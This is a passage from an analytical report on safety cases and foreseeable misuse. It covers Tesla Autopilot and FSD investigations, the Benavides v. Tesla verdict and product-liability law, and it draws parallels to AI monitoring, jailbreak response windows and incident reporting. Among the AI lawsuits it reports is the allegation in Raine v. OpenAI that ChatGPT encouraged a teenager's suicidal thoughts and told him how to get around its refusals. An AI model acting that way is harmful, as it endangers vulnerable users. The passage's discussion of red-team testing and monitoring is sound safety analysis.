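| Response at the limit | Lower the maximum speed for the system until the maker finds the cause | Send destructive commands to an automated reviewer and keep deleted files for 30 days |

Failures will sometimes exceed the number the assumption allows by chance, so each limit is set above that number. If exactly 5% of drivers fail, the maker should expect 50 failures in 1,000 drifts, and failures will reach the limit of 65 in about 2% of months. If the failure rate rises to 8%, they will reach it in about 97% of months. For the agent, the false alarm rate is about 4%, and the developer would almost certainly notice if users began approving 20% of the planted commands.

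Staying below the limit doesn't prove the assumption. As in the earlier example, 300 planted commands support a 90% catch rate only if users approve no more than about 20. If they approve 21 to 39, the result neither supports nor refutes the assumption, and the developer should collect more data.

Both indicators miss some cases. The car may not record a drift if its cameras have lost the lane markings. Planted commands can't test users who have switched approval off, so the developer should count those users separately. Both companies should also analyze new and experienced customers separately, since supervision can get worse over a few weeks.

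The company should set the limit and the response before release. Otherwise, managers who see 70 failures in a month may decide that the limit should be 75. Wagner and Carlan recommend that a violation of the limit trigger a predefined process, which may include taking the whole fleet off the road while engineers look for the cause. The maker of a Level 2 car can take the milder step of disabling the driver assistance, since customers can still drive the car without it.

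### When the maker doesn't hear about crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or require a tow truck. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about.

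Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Both cars could send data to Ford, but the company hadn't designed its data programmes to detect reportable crashes, and the programmes didn't transmit whether an airbag had gone off. In Philadelphia, the car automatically called the emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't show whether BlueCruise was on.

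NTSB found large differences in what makers had reported by December 2025.

| Makers | Level 2 crashes reported since July 2021 |
|---|---|
| Nine makers | Fewer than 10 each |
| Eight makers | 10 to 31 each |
| Two makers | 60 and 99 |
| Tesla | 2,439 |

Tesla's reports made up about 85% of the total. Its cars may have more crashes because they cover more miles with the system on, or because the system performs differently. But Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data sent by the cars, while Ford may have learned of only two of its 35 that way. More than half of the model-year 2023 cars from nine other large makers could keep themselves centred in a lane, so those makers' low totals are hard to believe. The NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't include all of these crashes.

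Ranking makers by these totals would penalise the one that detects crashes best. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers automatically of reportable crashes. That would make the counts more comparable, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven with the system on.

The public sees even less than the regulator does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that federal filings listed three more deadly crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly on, but that redactions limit what outsiders can learn from them. Without details of the driver's conduct, an outside reviewer can't tell whether such crashes count against an assumption that drivers will supervise the system.

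### The recall of two million Teslas

Tesla's 2023 recall is the largest attempt so far to fix an assumption about drivers after release. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating Autopilot and reviewed 956 crashes in which the system was allegedly on. It noticed a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen.

About half of the 956 cases lacked enough data, were another vehicle's fault or didn't involve Autopilot, according to The Washington Times (2024). In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak controls on drivers' attention and the confidence it encouraged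 by doing so much of the driving.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the remedy's five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that Autopilot has stopped steering | An optional setting that also switches off cruise control when the driver overrides the steering, so the car slows noticeably |
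| Drivers use Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop supervising later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

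In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA began reviewing whether it had worked. The agency had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six were losses of control on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental steering override. When NHTSA covered the cabin camera in tests, the warnings began no earlier than before the recall. Drivers had to opt in to the first change in the table, and they could reverse it, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it.

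Twenty crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it. NHTSA needed to compare crash rates to find that out, so it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent. A maker that records such a prediction before an update can later compare it with the actual results.

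NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had received the update. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers supervise the cars. A safety case would be wrong to cite it as evidence that drivers now pay attention, just as it would be wrong to cite the owner's manual.

### Full Self-Driving and the sleeping drivers

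NHTSA has since opened investigations of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that can obey traffic signals and change lanes but still requires the driver's full attention. One investigation, concerning poor visibility, began in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall.

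FSD is supposed to recognise when glare or fog has degraded its cameras and warn the driver. Tesla has updated this function, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified. The agency found further crashes in which the system didn't notice the problem or warned the driver too late. An author who assumes that "the driver takes over when warned" has to show that the warning comes in time, because a driver who takes over after a late warning can still crash. NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July 2026, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more data.

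Electrek also reports NHTSA's finding that Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes, so the regulator's count may be incomplete even for the maker with by far the most reports.

A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that the investigation came after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes.

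The September 2026 letter in that headline came from Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois. He cited a report by NBC News, which had found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

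Forty-three videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep, and some people may have been pretending. One genuine video would refute the claim that the monitor always keeps drivers awake, but not the claim that it nearly always does. Tesla could measure this better than NBC News, because its cars have cabin cameras and can send data to the company. It could publish how many times per million miles its cars detect a driver with closed eyes, and how quickly the driver or the car responds. That count would miss sleeping drivers whom the camera doesn't detect, so Tesla would also have to test the camera on drivers wearing sunglasses or hats.

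### Thresholds and incident reports for AI

The capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks mostly indicate how much protection a hazard needs, not how much risk may remain afterwards, so they are not acceptance criteria. Feakins and colleagues compare them to safety integrity levels, such as the car industry's ASILs, which also indicate the protection needed. OpenAI and Google judge the remaining risk qualitatively. Clymer and colleagues suggest converting qualitative risk levels into numbers, which reviewers could at least dispute.

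Waiting for harm is an even worse test for AI than for cars. By the same formula, a year without a catastrophe shows with 95% confidence only that catastrophes happen fewer than three times a year on average. Developers therefore need leading indicators, such as how long outsiders take to find a jailbreak, how many banned users return and how many planted commands users approve. These figures would fit well in the regular public risk reports that Anthropic's policy provides for. If a report gave each indicator's value and limit, readers could see an assumption weakening before anyone was harmed.

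The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the approach in car safety. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, to allow a safety margin, and to keep monitoring the most capable models after release. They also agree to report serious incidents, with a first report due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. California's law on frontier AI generally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

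These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or its model's part in it. Under such a rule, the month when Ford didn't know about Philadelphia wouldn't have counted toward the deadline. AI developers may take even longer to find out. The family of a chatbot user who dies may never see the conversations, and someone who uses a downloaded model to write malware leaves no record with the model's developer. An incident reporting system for AI therefore needs to let hospitals, police and victims report harm directly, as well as require developers to report it.

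### A one-month window for corrections

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case includes a response time in its argument. If testing after release predicts that risk will rise above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

They admit that one month is arbitrary but explain how a developer could justify its choice. In a simulation with example figures, someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards on every request. Risk rises gradually, because a novice who starts that day still needs months of work to cause large-scale harm. The risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a correction within one month is fast enough. One month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause serious harm in a few days.

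The month starts when the developer notices the problem. If attackers shared the jailbreak privately for ten weeks before then, a correction that took another month would come too late. A developer should therefore test how quickly it detects jailbreaks as well as how quickly it responds. For example, a red team could circulate a new jailbreak in a controlled way and record how long the monitoring staff take to find it. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release.

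Like the uplift model, the simulation holds the number of attempts fixed. If a well-publicised jailbreak attracted new attackers, risk would exceed the threshold sooner.

### Safety at release and safety over a system's life

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that research on frontier AI safety cases uses the term but not enough of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. In much of the AI literature, researchers instead ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and argue that it is safe because the developer's tests found nothing seriously wrong.

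They compare AI with aircraft. An airliner is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during tests. They want AI safety cases to cover choices about training data and model design, the testing before release, and monitoring until the developer withdraws the model. Without this, they fear "paper safety", in which the company uses the document merely to approve a decision it has already made.

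They concede that several AI papers mention these stages, though in little detail. Clymer and colleagues' example covers the period after release more fully. It depends on continuous testing and a deadline for corrections, and they call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". This answers part of the criticism, but their argument still begins with a finished model and includes little evidence about how the developer trained it.

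AI developers also have a reason to rely on tests. An aircraft engineer can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data and architecture. Evidence about early decisions is therefore less useful for AI than for aircraft, but it still helps. For example, a developer that removed material on weapons from the training data has another argument for safety if the model's refusals fail.

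The car industry doesn't always meet the York standard either. ISO 21448 had no clause on the operation phase until 2022, and in 2024 Ford learned about a fatal crash from an online forum. Feakins and colleagues describe good practice, and AI developers shouldn't assume that every older industry follows it.

But their criticism is largely right for assumptions about users. Tests at release can't show how drivers will behave after a month with the system, how programmers will approve commands after 750 sessions, or which jailbreaks people will share next year. Early design decisions also determine how much a developer has to assume in the safety case. A developer that makes its agent's deletions reversible from the start relies much less on the person approving commands than a developer that discovers after release that nobody reads them.

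## Who is held responsible when misuse was foreseeable

If an assumption about users turns out to be false and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. The maker will usually argue that the user ignored its instructions. That is rarely a complete defence, because courts applying product-liability law in the United States and Europe also consider whether the maker should have expected people to ignore them.

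### Defects, warnings and shares of fault

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The defect may lie in the design, in how that particular item was made, or in the warnings.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains two tests for a design defect in Florida. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended use or in any use the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Foreseeable misuse therefore counts against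 the maker, but the maker doesn't have to choose the safest possible design or prevent every injury.

A maker must also warn of a product's dangers unless they are obvious or the user already knows about them. A claim about a badly worded warning usually fails if the user never read the warning. The claim can survive if the user didn't read it because of the maker's failing, such as putting the warning where it was hard to find.

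Comparative fault divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose a lane-keeping system steers a car into a pedestrian while the driver is reading their phone. The jury values the pedestrian's loss at $1 million and finds the driver 60% responsible and the maker 40%. In Florida, the maker owes $400,000, and if the driver has no money or insurance, the pedestrian never receives the other $600,000. A driver who sued over their own injuries would probably get nothing, because since 2023 Florida has barred most claims by people who are more than half responsible for their own harm.

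### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) explains that he was on a call to an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

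McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on such roads. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. Its sensors later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake.

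In ISO's terms, McGee's conduct included both direct and indirect misuse. The manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he used it on a two-lane county road, where Tesla's software let him switch it on. Reaching for the phone left him unable to correct the car.

Tesla's records also showed that McGee supervised Autopilot poorly. When a driver ignored enough warnings, Autopilot switched itself off, which the parties called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on his final drive. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. The strikeouts were an early sign that he wasn't supervising, but Tesla had no effective response.

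Tesla blamed McGee alone. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) quotes Tesla's statement that no technology available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. In court, Tesla argued that industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system, and that it had given McGee extensive warnings. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

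The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, as Cadillac did with its Super Cruise system, and monitored drivers more effectively. One of their experts said that a week's suspension after three strikeouts would have prevented the crash. Their lawyer accepted that McGee was negligent but faulted Tesla's choice of words (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. By comparison, a C1 controllability rating allows for no more than 1% of drivers failing to avoid harm.

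In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the design and warning claims to go to trial. She reasoned that an injury can have several causes, so McGee's admission that he should have been watching didn't make him the only cause. Tesla had argued that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. Bloom asked instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was equally obvious. McGee had testified that he knew he was responsible for driving but thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would "avoid crashes". Many drivers in the Volvo experiments had the same expectation.

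In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts Tesla owed.

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
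| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.6 million** |

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the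 compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Tesla had won earlier trials. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose car had swerved into a kerb with Autopilot on. Tesla pointed out that she had used the system on city streets against the manual's advice. In October 2023, a jury in Riverside County, California, cleared Tesla over a crash that killed Micah Lee and seriously injured his two passengers. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

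Marquette University Law School suggests that one reason Benavides might turn out differently is that the victims were outside the car. Jurors may find it harder to reject a bystander's claim on the grounds that the driver should have been more careful. But Lee's passengers weren't driving either, and they lost. Two or three trials with different facts can't show which difference mattered.

Tesla also won a Florida appeal in early 2025 over the Delray Beach crash. The court held that the evidence didn't justify a claim for punitive damages, and Tesla (2025) argues that the evidence in Benavides was materially identical. In October 2026, a federal appeals court broke up a class action by customers who accused Tesla of misleading them about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. That lawsuit was over marketing, so the decision didn't concern responsibility for a crash.

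Many cases never reach a jury. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine at about 70 mph. The driver died and his brother was badly hurt. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The settlement is confidential and does not establish who was at fault. If Tesla tends to settle the strongest claims against it and fight the weakest, its trial record will look better than the full set of crashes would justify.

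### Raine v. OpenAI and related suits

Families have made similar arguments about chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, claiming defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If so, the flags resemble McGee's strikeouts, because the company's own system had detected a problem that the company didn't act on.

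In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited everyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

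The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. The complaint alleges that the chatbot told him how to get around its refusals. Both sides' claims are allegations, not court findings.

OpenAI's argument about its terms is weaker than its argument about causation. A company that trains a chatbot to recommend crisis lines and asks for a parent's consent expects some of its users to be suicidal and some to be teenagers. It is harder to determine whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, because that depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to that question, but they also made him the kind of user who most needed the safeguards to work.

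In a related case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The ruling did not decide whether the app caused the death. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury reached a verdict in those cases.

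People continued to sue OpenAI through 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's June claim over her daughter's death. In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that a lack of safeguards had let ChatGPT deepen his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits don't show how often chatbots cause harm, but they make it harder for any developer to call this kind of use unforeseeable in future.

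### Laws that assign responsibility in advance

Benavides Leon's family waited more than six years for a verdict, and the appeal continued after that. Britain and the EU have passed laws that settle some of these questions before anyone gets hurt.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car doesn't count as self-driving if a person has to monitor it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. The driver of a Level 2 car therefore remains legally responsible for the driving. If the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how it drives.

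Some of these cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take the controls. While the car is driving itself, this person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They keep other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car asks them to take over, their immunity lasts until the end of a set transition period. The car must also be able to cope safely if they don't respond, so the law doesn't assume that they always will.

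To deal with names like "Autopilot", the Act also lets the government reserve certain terms for authorised self-driving vehicles, and makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove a defect in the software.

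The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer-made version of openpilot might be exempt, but a company that sold a device running it would not be.

A court applying the directive must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. According to the directive's introduction, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse resulting from lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and companies can't exclude their liability to injured people by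 contract. A chatbot developer therefore couldn't escape liability by having users agree to use the service at their own risk.

The directive also treats bystanders differently than Florida law does. Under the directive, a court may reduce an injured person's compensation for that person's own fault, but not because somebody else contributed to the harm. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But European courts usually award much less for such injuries, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

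### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes a broader criticism of blaming the user. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened, can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the company behind it.

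The Tempe crash fits Elish's description fairly well. In 2019, prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators also faulted Uber, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Elish's idea doesn't make Vasquez blameless, but it suggests that punishing her did little to fix the arrangement that put her in that position.

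People who approve an AI agent's commands could also be blamed for harm they had little chance of preventing. If they catch only about one dangerous command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the approval step mainly lets the developer blame them for the ones they miss. Whoever reviews the safety case should ask whether the people approving commands had enough information, time and authority to prevent the harm. If they didn't, their approval is not a real safeguard, even if a court would hold them responsible.

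Britain's user-in-charge rule protects people from some of this blame, but only in cars that can drive themselves. It doesn't cover drivers of Level 2 cars, who have to supervise for hours with little to do.

### Paying for harm and preventing it

A verdict that blames the user may settle who pays, but it doesn't make the next accident less likely, and neither does an NTSB finding of probable cause. If careless supervision leads to 100 serious crashes a year, a safety assessor has to count all 100, however much blame juries assign to the drivers.

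The 33% in Benavides also measures blame, not risk, so it doesn't mean that a better Autopilot would have prevented a third of such crashes. Suspending McGee's access to Autopilot for a week might have prevented this crash entirely, or he might still have dropped his phone and crashed while driving manually.

Dividing the fault can discourage a useful safety measure. Suppose each of those 100 crashes causes $5 million of harm to bystanders, and a better driver monitor would prevent 40 of them for $100 million a year. The monitor would prevent $200 million of harm, so it is worth fitting. But if juries usually assign the maker 33% of the fault, the monitor saves the maker only $66 million in compensation, and a maker that considered only its legal bills would leave it out.

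Bystanders have the strongest complaint about such a decision. A driver chooses to use the system and may save some effort by doing so, but Benavides Leon and Angulo hadn't bought the car, read its manual or accepted its warnings. A user who agrees to take responsibility can't consent for everyone they might hit.

There is also a serious case for holding users responsible. People who know they will have to pay for carelessness have a reason to be careful, and if makers paid for everything, careful customers would subsidise reckless ones through higher prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that the verdict also gives makers the wrong incentive, because Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, which the Chamber says would lead to more deaths. It adds that extra safeguards can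 cause problems such as needless braking.

The strength of this argument depends on the product. Automatic emergency braking appears to prevent crashes, so driving it off the market would do harm. Cicchino found no such benefit from partial automation, which makes it harder to argue that losing Autopilot's steering would lead to many deaths. The argument is stronger for some AI tools. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were right more often with AI advice, even though they sometimes accepted its errors. If developers had to pay for every bad answer that a doctor accepted, they might withdraw a tool that helps patients overall.

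Deterrence is also of limited use to a safety case. McGee risked injury, prosecution and a lawsuit each time he looked away, and he still had 23 strikeouts. The volunteers in the Volvo field trials were legally responsible for their driving too, so their measured behaviour already includes any deterrent effect of the law. A maker can't use those results and also assume that liability will make drivers more careful. If a new law increased the penalties, the maker would have to measure drivers' behaviour again to see whether it had changed.
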